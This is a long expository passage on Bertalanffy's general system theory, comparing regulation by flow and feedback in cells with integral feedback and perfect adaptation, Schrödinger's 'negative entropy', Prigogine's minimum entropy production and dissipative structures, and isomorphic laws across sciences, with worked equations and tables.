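- Its causes run one way along a chain, from stimulus to receptor to control apparatus to response, and the feedback loop only connects the end of the chain to the beginning. In primary regulation, many processes act on one another at once.
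- It takes in information but is closed to matter and energy.

He concluded that cybernetics is a special case of system theory. He argued that adding constraints to a system of freely interacting processes can turn it into a machine, but that one cannot start with machines and arrive at free interaction.

Bertalanffy's criterion that feedback systems are closed to matter and energy is wrong as it stands. One of his own examples of feedback was the governor of a steam engine, and the engine it controls takes in coal and gives off smoke. Drack and Pouvreau trace the mistake to a remark by the cybernetician Warren McCulloch about activity in "closed circuits". A circuit of causes can be closed even though fuel flows through the machine.

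A governor has no metabolism and does not replace its worn parts, but these traits can't define secondary regulation, because the pancreas, which helps to control blood sugar, replaces its cells.

### The cyberneticians' reply

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a leading cybernetician, defined feedback more broadly than Bertalanffy did. For Ashby, feedback exists between two parts of a system whenever each affects the other. He gave the example

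dx/dt = 2xy

dy/dt = x − y²

where the rate of change of each variable depends on the other. If the first equation were dx/dt = 2x, then y would no longer affect x and there would be no feedback. By this test, Bertalanffy's own model of a cell already contains feedback, because sugar and storage compound turn into each other.

Engineers objected that on this definition even a pendulum has feedback, between its position and its momentum. Ashby answered that a theory that limited feedback to cases with an actual wire or nerve would be full of irrelevancies. He added that the exact definition hardly matters, because a system with many cross-connections has to be studied as a whole, not as a set of separate loops. Bertalanffy made a very similar complaint about feedback.

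Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat (1948), that casts doubt on the criterion of a pre-existing arrangement. It had to keep certain essential variables within limits. When a disturbance pushed one outside its limits, the machine changed its own configuration by a kind of trial and error until it was stable again. Bertalanffy could have replied that Ashby had built this capacity for change into the machine beforehand, but an embryo's genes also exist before it develops, and he did not think this made its recovery secondary.

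Ashby's work on the homeostat led to his law of requisite variety, published in 1956. Roughly, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. A thermostat connected only to a heater, for example, cannot cool a room on a hot day. The law applies to regulators made of any material, so cybernetics had produced the kind of general principle Bertalanffy wanted from system theory.

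The philosopher John O. Wisdom thought that neither cybernetics nor system theory was part of the other. He welcomed Bertalanffy's work on open systems and equifinality, and said that most of system theory had nothing to do with cybernetics. He also criticized cyberneticians for claiming too much, since many processes in the nervous system involve no feedback. But according to Drack and Pouvreau, he would not have accepted that cybernetics was merely a branch of system theory.

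The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a more damaging objection in a review of Bertalanffy's 1968 book. He wrote that the distinction between feedback systems and dynamical systems is "only one of emphasis", because the same mathematics of stability covers both. Bertalanffy largely conceded the mathematical point in an appendix to a revised edition. He called the two approaches "languages" and agreed that one can sometimes translate between them. Volterra's predator-prey equations, for instance, can also be written as feedback circuits. But he maintained that in real systems the free interplay of forces obviously differs from control by a fixed structure.

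### How much the flow corrects

Bertalanffy's three-substance model of a cell makes it possible to measure how well a flow regulates without any added controller. Sugar enters at the rate K₁(X − x₁), where X and x₁ are the concentrations outside and inside, and breaks down at the rate k₃x₁. Exchange with storage cancels out in the steady state, so the sugar settles at

x₁* = K₁X/(K₁ + k₃)

With K₁ = 1, X = 10 and k₃ = 1, the level is 5. If an enzyme then becomes more active, so that k₃ rises to 3 and stays there, the level falls to 2.5. With the inflow fixed at 5 units an hour, it would have fallen to 5/3, or 1.67. It falls less because sugar enters faster when there is less of it inside, so the inflow rises from 5 to 7.5. The extra inflow prevents a quarter of the fall that would have occurred with a fixed inflow. Preventing all of it would take an inflow of 15 units an hour.

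A faster exchange with the surroundings would hold the level steadier. If K₁ were 100, the same change in k₃ would lower the level only from 9.90 to 9.71. But the cell's sugar concentration would then be almost the same as that of its surroundings, and would change whenever theirs did.

An engineer could describe this inflow as proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the deviation from a set value, here X, or 10. Proportional control of this kind leaves a lasting error, because the correction would disappear if the deviation did. This supports Rosen, since the same equation describes the cell and a simple controller. Still, it would be odd to say that the cell is aiming at 10, because it cannot reach that level as long as it uses any sugar.

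### Accumulating the error

Integral feedback removes the lasting error, as it did in the A–B network with a robust amount of A. Because the correction depends on the running total of the deviation, it keeps growing for as long as the level is too low. Suppose the cell also makes a pump protein that brings in u extra units of sugar an hour, and that u changes at the rate

du/dt = 3(5 − x₁)

The pump's contribution can stay constant only when x₁ is 5. After k₃ rises to 3, u grows from zero to 10, which together with the ordinary inflow of 5 gives the required 15. The storage compound slows these changes without affecting where they end. If we leave it out, the level after t hours is

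x₁(t) = 5 − 5(e^(−t) − e^(−3t))

The table compares this with the other two cases.

| Hours after k₃ rises | Inflow fixed at 5 | Flow alone | Flow and integral feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.91 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.99 |

All three systems are equifinal, so we cannot use equifinality to identify which of them contains a controller. The difference appears only after a lasting change in a parameter.

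Biologists use the term perfect adaptation for a return to exactly the original level while the disturbance continues. The adaptation is robust if it does not depend on particular values of the rate constants. In this example, the level returns to 5 for many values of K₁, X and k₃, but not all. If k₃ is 1 and the outside concentration doubles to 20, the pump would have to remove 10 units of sugar an hour, but it can only bring sugar in, like the thermostat that can only heat.

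A system can adapt perfectly without feedback. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) gives the example of the incoherent feedforward motif, in which a signal affects the output by two routes with opposite effects. Suppose a signal S causes a cell to make a protein, y, at the rate S, and also to build up, more slowly, an enzyme that breaks the protein down at the rate Sy. When the signal gets stronger, the protein rises for a while and then returns to 1. But if the enzyme becomes twice as effective, the protein falls to a half and stays there, because nothing in the cell responds to the amount of protein. Integral feedback would correct that change too. Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, describe it as well known that, for a large class of nonlinear systems, robust perfect adaptation occurs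 if and only if the system has integral feedback.

### Integral feedback made of reactions

Ordinary reactions can subtract x₁ from 5 and add up the results without a sensor or a computer. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes the usual method, in which the output controls how fast the cell makes some molecule, while an enzyme working at full capacity removes that molecule at a constant rate.

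Suppose the cell makes 20 − 3x₁ units of pump protein an hour, so that production slows as sugar accumulates, and removes 5 units an hour. The difference is 15 − 3x₁, or 3(5 − x₁). The sugar level of 5, which no component of the cell stores, is the level at which production and removal balance, like the final level in Bertalanffy's one-substance vessel.

*Escherichia coli* seems to use an arrangement of this kind in chemotaxis, its swimming towards food. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, the bacterium changes how often it turns, then returns to its earlier rate even though the chemical is still there. Barkai and Leibler proposed a model of this adaptation, and there is experimental evidence that it stays precise when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly.

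In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that integral feedback is built into the structure of that model. In the model, one enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate, and another removes them only from active receptors. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the accumulated difference over time between the receptors' activity and one particular level. The receptors detect the chemical outside, but no separate part compares their activity with a set value.

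This fits poorly with Bertalanffy's claim that feedback develops late. He illustrated it with nerves and hormones, and a bacterium has neither. The case shows that a single cell can have such feedback, but not when it first evolved, because *E. coli* is a modern organism.

In 2014, *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* proposed another design, which uses two molecules that inactivate each other. Suppose a cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ and Z₂ at the rate θx, where x is the amount of the protein to be regulated, and that Z₁ increases the production of x. Each time a Z₁ meets a Z₂, one of each is lost, so these meetings do not affect the difference between them:

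d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θx

The difference between the two amounts is the accumulated error, and it stops changing only when x = μ/θ.

In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation* (2019), Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues built this controller in *E. coli* from two proteins of another bacterium, SigW and RsiW. SigW switched on the genes for the regulated protein, AraC, and for a green fluorescent protein that showed how much AraC there was. AraC switched on the gene for RsiW, which bound SigW and inactivated it. The team then made the cells produce an enzyme that breaks down AraC and the fluorescent protein. Fluorescence hardly changed in cells with the feedback loop, but in cells without it, fluorescence fell by more than 40 per cent in most of the conditions tested.

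In a second experiment, the same controller regulated a gene that the bacteria needed for growth. When the temperature dropped from 37 °C to 30 °C, cells with the loop kept growing at the same rate at the setting tested, while cells without it slowed significantly.

The controller rejected the disturbance fully only over about a three-fold range of output, and cells with the loop tended to differ from one another more than cells without it. *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation* (Agrawal, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) tested a synthetic integral controller of gene expression outside living cells, so the principle does not depend on a living cell.

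Aoki and colleagues also proved that, when molecule numbers fluctuate by chance, a controller made of reactions must contain such a pair of molecules to give perfect adaptation in whatever network it is attached to. Perfect adaptation here means that the average over many cells, or over a long time in one cell, returns to its set value. Without chance fluctuations, other designs also work.

Gupta and Khammash (2022), in *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, asked what a network needs for its output to withstand lasting changes in virtually all its parameters. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) shows that in networks with this property, a weighted sum of the amounts of certain substances is the integrator. In the two-molecule controller, the weights are 1 for Z₁ and −1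 for Z₂. One could analyse such a network entirely as a set of interacting reactions, as Bertalanffy did with metabolism, and still find integral feedback in it.

### A difference of kind, degree or description

These examples do not fit Bertalanffy's criteria. The criteria were supposed to mark off one kind of system, but a system can meet one of them and fail the others. The circuit in Aoki's bacteria depends on a pre-existing arrangement, because the team designed its genes. But its two proteins inactivate each other, so they do not form a one-way chain, and the circuit is open to matter, since the cells make both proteins from food.

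A better candidate for a difference of kind is whether a lasting disturbance leaves a lasting error. Even this difference becomes gradual in growing cells, because growth dilutes the controller. A single increase in volume need not matter. In models by Ruoff, Agafonov and colleagues (2019), in *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations*, the regulated compound returned exactly to its set value after a sudden change in volume. Continuous dilution is harder to correct. If dilution removes the pump protein at the rate δu, the pump equation becomes

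du/dt = 3(5 − x₁) − δu

and the sugar no longer returns fully to 5:

| Dilution rate δ, per hour | Final sugar level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.71 |
| 1 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 2.67 |
| No pump at all | 2.50 |

Regulation ranges continuously from flow alone to perfect integral feedback, and most cells may fall somewhere in between. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Aoki and colleagues concluded from simulations that dilution need not cause a large error in practice.

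The argument that regulation by flow and regulation by feedback differ only in description relies on the fact that very different equipment can follow the same equations. *Rapid prototyping and design of cybergenetic single-cell controllers* describes a controller whose reactions existed only in a computer simulation. A microscope measured the fluorescence of real cells, the computer used the measurement to update the simulated reactions, and a light acted on the cells in proportion to the simulated amount of the controlling molecule. Like a thermostat, this set-up has a separate sensor and a fixed apparatus, but its equations are those of a chemical reaction. Equations alone therefore leave out the distinction that mattered to Bertalanffy. This is an advantage for some purposes, and *Perfect adaptation in biology* argues that structural constraints let biologists set aside implementation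 details.

The details matter again when something breaks. If the microscope fails, the cells under it can't repair it, whereas a bacterium that loses some of its SigW can make more. This ability depends on the metabolism that supplies the cell with new proteins. Feedback doesn't explain it, since a thermostat also regulates by feedback but makes none of its own parts. Rubin and colleagues note that early cyberneticians treated all circular causation as feedback, but that one of them, Heinz von Foerster, also described a circular process as a state that reproduces itself, as an organism does.

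## Order in open systems from Schrödinger to Prigogine

A bacterium replaces its lost proteins by building ordered molecules out of simpler ones. This seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder tends to grow. Vitalists cited the apparent conflict as evidence for their view, as they had cited divided embryos. Bertalanffy answered both arguments by saying that organisms are open systems. But different physics explains how an organism stays ordered and how it reaches the same final state from different starting conditions.

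The best-known account of how organisms stay ordered came from the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944), he argued that everything an organism does produces entropy, which it has to get rid of to stay alive. He called this feeding on "negative entropy". He thought that what an animal gains by eating could not be matter as such, since any atom of nitrogen is as good as another, or energy, since an adult contains about as much of it one day as the next. Entropy is k log D, where k is a constant and D measures disorder, so entropy with a minus sign is k log (1/D), a measure of order. Animals take in highly ordered compounds and return them in a degraded form, and plants get their order from sunlight.

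Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, points out that little of this was new. Helmholtz and Kelvin had noticed the tension between life and the second law almost a century earlier, and Schrödinger's friend Frederick Donnan had written in 1928 that "equilibrium is death". The thermodynamics was also a digression in Schrödinger's book, which was mostly about heredity.

### The entropy balance

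Bertalanffy used a more exact version, which he credited to the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine:

dS = d_eS + d_iS

Here dS is the change in a system's entropy, d_eS is the entropy that enters with heat or matter minus the entropy that leaves, and d_iS is the entropy produced inside the system. By the second law, d_iS is never negative. In an isolated system d_eS is zero, so its entropy cannot fall. Any other system can lose entropy if it exports more than it produces, as the covered cup of coffee did while it cooled.

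Suppose a resting adult gives off 100 watts of heat at a body temperature of 310 kelvin (37 °C), does no external work and lives entirely on glucose, which the body converts to carbon dioxide and liquid water. The heat carries away 0.323 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, which is the heat output divided by the temperature. The reaction uses 103 watts of free energy, about 3 per cent more than it releases as heat, and dividing that by 310 kelvin gives the rate at which the body produces entropy.

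| Source of change | Joules per kelvin per second |
|---|---|
| Produced inside the body | +0.332 |
| Carried out by heat | −0.323 |
| Carried out by matter, on balance | −0.009 |
| Change in the body's entropy | 0 |

The body's state stays the same, and the second law holds because the surroundings gain more entropy than the body exports. When the body gives off 100 joules of heat, a room at 20 °C gains 0.341 joules per kelvin of entropy, which is more than the body exports because the room is cooler. In a day the body exports about as much entropy as 23 kilograms of ice gain by melting.

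### Negative entropy or free energy

The table also shows why Schrödinger's phrase was misleading. Almost all the entropy leaves as heat, and very little of the export depends on the difference in entropy between food and waste. Francis Simon, a former colleague at Oxford, objected in 1946 that the argument could not explain why people eat food instead of charcoal. In a note added to the 1948 edition, Schrödinger agreed that the energy in food matters and that the body disposes of its surplus entropy by giving off heat. He wrote that he would have used the term "free energy" if he had been writing for physicists, but feared that other readers would notice only the word "energy".

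People cannot live on charcoal because they have no enzymes that can burn it at body temperature. A lack of free energy is not the reason either, since charcoal and oxygen together have plenty of it.

Two Nobel laureates were harsher in 1987, in a volume for Schrödinger's centenary. The chemist Linus Pauling called the discussion "vague and superficial" and, as Nicholson reports, said it had made "a negative contribution" to biology. He objected that Schrödinger never defined the system. Gnaiger (1994), in *Negative Entropy for Living Systems*, sets out Pauling's example of a cold-blooded animal in a capsule that lets heat through but no matter. While the animal lives on its reserves, its free energy must fall, but its entropy may rise or fall depending on the reactions, so its free energy, unlike its entropy, gives the direction of change.

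The molecular biologist Max Perutz added that the free energy cells get from ATP comes mainly from heat content, not entropy. Gnaiger replies that this is true under the standard conditions of biochemistry, but that entropy can account for 40 per cent at the ratios of ATP to ADP found in cells. He also shows that the two descriptions agree for a body in a steady state that does no outside work, because the free energy taken in with food then equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy exported. In the example above, this is 310 × 0.332, or 103 watts. Schrödinger's account was therefore defensible for a resting adult, but free energy is the safer term because it also covers the animal in the capsule. The wording is still disputed, and *Erwin Schrödinger and Negative Entropy*, a recent preprint, rejects both "negative entropy" and the description of entropy as disorder.

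Pauling's other objection matters more for equifinality. He thought the real question about life was how an organism puts its amino acids in the right sequence, and that the answer lay in its genes, not in any entropy from outside. A rough calculation supports him. If a body contains 10 kilograms of protein, with all twenty amino acids equally common, fixing the whole sequence instead of leaving it to chance lowers the entropy by about 2,300 joules per kelvin. A resting adult exports that much entropy in less than two hours. A body full of useless proteins, each with an equally definite sequence, would have almost exactly the same entropy, so we cannot distinguish it from a living one by its entropy balance.

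Schrödinger seems to have accepted this. In a 1953 letter that Nicholson quotes, he contrasted the "insignificant thermodynamic value" of the order in a cat or an oak tree with its significance for us.

### Minimum entropy production

The balance does not determine which steady state a system reaches. In 1947 Prigogine proved a theorem that seemed to fill this gap. Under certain conditions, the steady state is the one in which the system produces entropy as slowly as outside constraints allow.

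Consider two chambers of gas joined by a porous plug, with one chamber kept hotter than the other. The temperature difference, X₁, drives heat through the plug and also pushes some gas through. As gas collects on one side, a pressure difference, X₂, builds up and pushes it back. In suitable units, let the flow of heat, J₁, and the flow of gas, J₂, be

J₁ = 2X₁ + X₂

J₂ = X₁ + X₂

The rate of entropy production is J₁X₁ + J₂X₂. If X₁ stays at 1, this works out as

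σ = 1 + J₂²

which is lowest when J₂ is zero. That is also the steady state, because the amount of gas in each chamber stops changing only when no gas flows. Heat continues to flow, so entropy production stays at 1 and the chambers never reach equilibrium.

*Energy conversion theorems for some linear steady-states* (2021) lists the conditions. The flows must be proportional to the forces that drive them, which is generally true only near equilibrium. The effect of X₂ on the heat flow must equal the effect of X₁ on the gas flow; here both coefficients are 1. Such equalities are called the Onsager reciprocal relations, after the chemist Lars Onsager. Any flow not maintained from outside must also be free to fall to zero. If the coefficient of X₁ in the second equation were 0.5 instead of 1, the gas would stop flowing at X₂ = −0.5, but entropy production would be lowest at X₂ = −0.75.

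Where its conditions hold, the theorem provides a physical reason for equifinality. *Uncertainty Relations in Thermodynamics of Irreversible Processes on a Mesoscopic Scale* (2023) gives a version in which total entropy production never rises as the system approaches the steady state. Entropy production has a single minimum, so every initial pressure difference leads to the same final one. The chambers are closed to matter, though, and the flow of heat keeps them from equilibrium.

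This steady state is a poor model of a working cell. Suppose the gas returns to the first chamber through a small turbine. The turbine's output is −J₂X₂, which is zero at minimum entropy production because no gas flows. Output is highest at X₂ = −0.5, where the system produces 25 per cent more entropy than the minimum. *Energy conversion theorems for some linear steady-states* describes how Stucki analysed oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells make most of their ATP, and found operating states other than minimum entropy production.

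### Bertalanffy's warning about reactions

In his 1968 book, Bertalanffy wrote that some biologists still took Prigogine's theorem as a general definition of the steady state. He warned that the theorem held only under restrictive conditions, as Prigogine well knew, and that "it does not define the steady state of chemical reaction systems".

A small example shows why. Let a substance X form reversibly from A and turn reversibly into B:

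A ⇌ X ⇌ B

An outside supply keeps A and B constant, and all four rate constants are 1. The amount of X then changes at the rate

dx/dt = A + B − 2x

so it settles at (A + B)/2 from any start. In units of the gas constant, entropy production is

σ = (A − x) ln(A/x) + (x − B) ln(x/B)

| A and B | Steady state of X | X at minimum entropy production |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 4.9 | 5 | 4.9995 |
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 3.93 |

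When A and B are nearly equal, the reactions are close to equilibrium and the theorem is almost exact. It fails when A is 9 and B is 1. If the vessel starts with 3.93 units of X, the amount rises to 5 and entropy production increases from 8.21 to 8.79. The theorem fails because a reaction's rate depends on the difference between two amounts, while the force behind it depends on the logarithm of their ratio, and these are proportional only when the amounts are nearly equal. The vessel is still fully equifinal, so equifinality does not depend on minimum entropy production.

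Even simple heat conduction obeys the theorem of minimum entropy production only approximately. If the ends of a metal rod are at 300 and 600 kelvin and its conductivity is constant, its midpoint settles at 450 kelvin, but entropy production would be lowest if the midpoint were at about 424 kelvin. *Covariant Thermodynamics and Relativity* (2011) derives the theorem for heat conduction only when temperature differences are small, and adds that systems far from equilibrium can do the opposite of what it predicts.

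Other physicists have proposed the opposite principle, that a system's flows produce as much entropy as possible. Polettini (2013) disputes this in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*. He gives a simple model that violates the relations the principle requires beyond the linear range, and argues that the minimum principle, rather than the maximum one, accounts for the steady state in networks of flows.

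### Rolls in a heated fluid

Prigogine's later work concerned systems far from equilibrium, where his theorem fails. He used the term "dissipative structures" for patterns that last only while a flow of energy maintains them. The Nobel committee's *Press release* (1977) on his chemistry prize explains that order tends to break down close to equilibrium but can persist far from it, where new structures can also form.

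The standard example is a thin layer of fluid heated from below. If the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, heat passes through by conduction and the fluid stays still. The warm fluid at the bottom is lighter and tends to rise, but friction and the loss of heat to its surroundings stop any small movement. Above a certain temperature difference, they can no longer stop it, and the fluid begins to circulate in rolls, rising in some places and sinking in others. In a layer of water 5 millimetres deep between two solid plates at room temperature, circulation begins at a difference of about 1 °C, and halving the depth raises this threshold eightfold.

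The rolls can raise or lower entropy production, depending on what the experimenter holds constant, so they do not minimize it in general. Convection carries more heat than conduction, so if the two plates stay at fixed temperatures, the moving fluid produces more entropy than still fluid would. If a heater supplies heat at a fixed rate instead, convection reduces the temperature difference and the fluid produces less.

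Let a be the speed of one roll, positive if it turns clockwise and negative if it turns anticlockwise. Near the threshold, a simple model of its growth is

da/dt = ra − a³

where r is negative below the threshold and positive above it. When r is negative, every starting movement dies away, so the layer is equifinal. When r is 0.04, the still state is unstable and there are two stable ones, at +0.2 and −0.2. A roll that begins with a speed of +0.001 ends at +0.2, and one that begins at −0.001 ends at −0.2. Random motion in the fluid is enough to produce either start. This is the same kind of split as in Schlögl's reaction, but the fluid can be in a sealed container that exchanges only heat.

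### The Brusselator

Prigogine's group in Brussels also devised a reaction scheme, the Brusselator, which can oscillate indefinitely:

A → X

2X + Y → 3X

B + X → Y + D

X → E

An outside supply keeps A and B constant, and the products D and E leave. If every rate constant is 1, the amounts of X and Y change at the rates

dx/dt = A + x²y − Bx − x

dy/dt = Bx − x²y

The only steady state is x = A and y = B/A. Bertalanffy's test for two interacting elements applies again. The two values of λ add up to B − 1 − A², and their product is A², which is always positive. The steady state is therefore stable when B is less than 1 + A² and unstable when B is greater.

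With A = 1, the threshold is B = 2. Small deviations from the steady state die out at B = 1.5, but at B = 3 they grow until the amounts of X and Y rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The Soviet chemist Boris Belousov made a real chemical mixture that oscillated like this, and Anatoly Zhabotinsky studied it further in the 1960s.

Such a cycle cannot occur where the near-equilibrium theorem holds, because entropy production would have to return to an earlier, higher value. The cycle is also not equifinal in Bertalanffy's sense, because two vessels that start differently can end up in the same cycle but remain permanently out of step, with X at its peak in one while it is low in the other.

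### Entropy and stability far from equilibrium

In 1964 Prigogine and his colleague Paul Glansdorff published a generalization of the minimum theorem, and four years later Bertalanffy wrote that its consequences had yet to be evaluated. One line of this work uses the second variation of entropy, which measures how the entropy of a mixture curves around a given state. Kondepudi and Prigogine write in *Modern Thermodynamics* (2015) that it yields a necessary condition for instability. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that a system will become unstable, as the Brusselator shows.

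Let p and q be small deviations of X and Y from their steady amounts. For an ideal mixture, the second variation is proportional to −G, where

G = p²/A + Aq²/B

G serves as a measure of distance from the steady state. Combining it with the reaction rates gives

dG/dt = 2[(B − 1)p²/A − A³q²/B]

If B is less than 1, both terms reduce G, so every small deviation must shrink. If B is greater than 1, a deviation in X alone makes G grow at first, so the entropy argument no longer guarantees stability. But the steady state remains stable up to B = 1 + A². With A = 2, it becomes unstable only above B = 5, and the entropy condition can't determine whether it is stable between 1 and 5. Finding the actual threshold requires solving for λ, whose values depend on the reaction rates.

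Reactions inside the Brusselator produce entropy throughout, and the system stays away from equilibrium because it exports that entropy. Its entropy balance therefore involves no reversal of the second law. Popular descriptions have claimed much more for the theory. The encyclopedia entry *Ilya Prigogine* credits Prigogine with discovering that energy flowing through a chemical system could reverse the second law's rule of maximum entropy, and also refers to criticism of the theory by Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox.

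### Which order arises

Two rolls that turn at the same speed in opposite directions carry the same heat between the plates and export entropy at the same rate, so no rule about the amount of entropy produced could predict which one forms. A slight tilt of the container or a trace of earlier stirring can determine the direction. Kondepudi and Prigogine write that beyond the point of instability there is "a multiplicity of states and unpredictability". Distance from equilibrium therefore does not determine whether different starting conditions lead to the same final state. The vessel supplied with 9 units of A and 1 of B and the heated layer are both far from equilibrium, but the vessel always ends with 5 units of X, while the rolls in the heated layer can end up turning in either direction.

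Bertalanffy was not consistent about how much the entropy balance explains. Early in the chapter that contains his warning about Prigogine's theorem, he uses the balance to explain why organisms can maintain their order and even evolve towards greater organization. Near the end he writes that no known physical law requires self-maintaining open systems to form in a "soup" of organic compounds, or to become more organized once they exist. The later passage is more careful, because a negative d_eS makes an increase in order possible but does not guarantee it.

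He suggested that "organizational forces" of some kind must supply what the balance leaves out, as the forces between atoms do in a growing crystal. Biologists later found something of this sort inside cells. Nicholson describes the mitotic spindle, which separates the chromosomes when a cell divides, as one of several structures that assemble themselves through random molecular interactions and persist only while energy flows through them. He regards whole organisms as dissipative structures too, though far more complex than a flame or a whirlpool.

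Organisms also contain order that can persist without a steady flow of energy. Convection rolls vanish soon after the heating stops, but a mouse embryo frozen in liquid nitrogen, with almost no metabolism, can still develop into a mouse after thawing. Schrödinger thought that an organism's order comes from order already present in its genes, which he compared to a solid crystal that heat hardly disturbs. Nicholson shows that some later writers, especially the ecologist Eric Schneider, misread this argument when they treated Schrödinger as a forerunner of Prigogine.

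## General system theory and the charges against it

Von Bertalanffy hoped that general system theory would supply the laws of organization that the entropy balance leaves out. Physics had good laws for simple machines and statistical laws for large numbers of molecules moving at random. It offered much less on what the mathematician Warren Weaver called organized complexity, where a limited number of parts interact strongly, as in a cell or a firm. Von Bertalanffy defined a system as a set of elements in interaction, and he looked for principles that would apply to all systems, or to large classes of them, whatever their elements.

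He also expected a practical benefit. Scientists kept rediscovering principles because they didn't know that someone in another field had already worked them out. A general theory would let them transfer models between sciences and help them recognize when a transfer was only a vague analogy.

His most ambitious aim was to unify the sciences. The usual proposal was to reduce every science to physics, which he thought far-fetched and possibly futile. He borrowed Aldous Huxley's comparison of the world to a Neapolitan ice cream, in which nobody can reduce the strawberry layer to the chocolate one. Physics, biology and social science would remain separate, unified by the laws they shared.

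But shared laws don't show that reduction is impossible. Bertalanffy explained the saying that a whole is more than the sum of its parts in a way that many reductionists could accept. He said that we can't work out what a whole does from parts studied in isolation, but we can if we also know how the parts are related. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1948 that we can understand an eye well in isolation, and that biologists should assume the same of everything else until they had clear evidence against it. Bertalanffy agreed about a heartbeat or the twitch of a muscle, but not about metabolism, growth or the development of an embryo. Some critics feared that talk of irreducible levels would discourage the analysis that was succeeding in molecular biology. Bertalanffy's definition need not discourage it, because it involves explaining a whole by analysing its parts and their relations.

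### The society

Bertalanffy had a paper on general system theory in proof at the end of the Second World War, but the journal issue was destroyed in the war. He believed he was the first to propose such a theory. However, Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, points out that Alexander Bogdanov had published a sophisticated theory of systems in Russia between about 1910 and 1913. Few people in the West knew of it until after the Cold War.

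In 1953 the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote to Bertalanffy that he had reached much the same conclusions from the social sciences. The two men then met at a research centre in Palo Alto, California, with the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport and the physiologist Ralph Gerard. They launched a Society for General System Theory at the 1954 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It soon took the less pretentious name of Society for General Systems Research. It aimed to look for the same laws in different fields, help scientists transfer them, encourage theory where there was none, and reduce duplicated work. Drack and Pouvreau date its formal establishment to 1956, when its yearbook, *General Systems*, first appeared.

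The society was never strictly separate from cybernetics, despite Bertalanffy's objections to that field. Ashby was the society's third president, and Heinz von Foerster was a later one. By the late 1960s general system theory also had a following among psychiatrists. Bertalanffy quotes a report of a 1967 symposium in Detroit at which hundreds of people stood all morning because the room, which held 1,500, was full.

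### One equation in several sciences

Bertalanffy's name for a law that recurs in unrelated fields was isomorphism, from the Greek for "same form". His simplest example begins with a number Q of things of one kind, such as bacteria or published papers, that changes at a rate depending only on Q. If nothing arises spontaneously, the rate is zero when Q is zero, and we can usually write it as a series:

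dQ/dt = a₁Q + a₁₁Q² + …

Keeping only the first term gives exponential growth, or exponential decay if a₁ is negative. Bertalanffy found this law in compound interest, bacterial populations, radioactive decay and the number of publications on fruit flies. Keeping the second term as well, with a₁₁ negative, gives the logistic curve, which levels off at −a₁/a₁₁. Pierre-François Verhulst had used it in 1838 to model human populations with limited resources.

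With a₁ = 0.5 per hour and a₁₁ = −0.005, the limit is 100. Starting from 1, the two curves give:

| Hours | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 55 | 36 |
| 12 | 403 | 80 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 99.6 |

Bertalanffy called such laws "a priori" in the sense that one can derive them before knowing what Q stands for.

He did not regard every resemblance as an isomorphism, and distinguished three levels. An analogy is a superficial likeness between things that share neither causes nor laws. Comparisons of a nation to an organism are usually of this kind. In a homology, different causes obey formally identical laws, as when bacteria and publications both grow exponentially. An explanation states the particular conditions and laws behind a particular thing. Explaining the growth of the bacteria requires knowing that each one divides in two and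 how long this takes.

Homology is the level that matters for general system theory, but two systems can share an equation without both being equifinal. The logistic equation describes population growth, and it also describes a closed flask in which a substance X turns another, A, into more X. The limit in the flask is the total of A and X. Suppose a population and a flask both follow the logistic curve in the table. If the population starts with 11 members instead of 1, it still ends at 100, because its resources determine the limit. If someone adds 10 extra units of X to the flask at the start, the total rises and X ends at 110. The population is therefore equifinal with respect to added members, but the flask is not equifinal with respect to added material. The form of the equation does not show this difference, because the same term stands for a parameter in the population and a conserved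 total in the flask.

Bertalanffy himself expected too much of one homology, between the growth of organs and the distribution of incomes. If an organ grows exponentially by 3 per cent a day and the whole body by 2 per cent, the organ's size is proportional to the body's size raised to the power 3/2, a relation biologists call allometric. Doubling the body then multiplies the organ by about 2.8. Pareto's law, which relates an income to the number of people who earn it, is also a power law, and Bertalanffy suggested a similar explanation for it, in which people take shares of national income according to their economic abilities, as organs take shares of the body's growth. But the biological derivation doesn't carry over to incomes, because it follows two quantities as they grow over time, whereas Pareto's law describes how many people earn each income at a single moment.

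### Equifinality among the principles

Bertalanffy used equifinality, along with feedback and Ashby's homeostat, as one of three scientific models of behaviour that seems to aim at a goal. It was therefore important to his argument that science can deal with direction and purpose.

He thought that some ideas, such as hierarchical order and feedback, apply broadly to material, psychological and social systems, but that the open-system model, defined by the exchange of matter, applies only to some of them. He warned against carelessly extending the model to fields it was not designed for. Elsewhere in the same book he was less cautious, writing that a generalized version of the model could be used at nonphysical levels and giving examples from ecology, psychology and philosophy.

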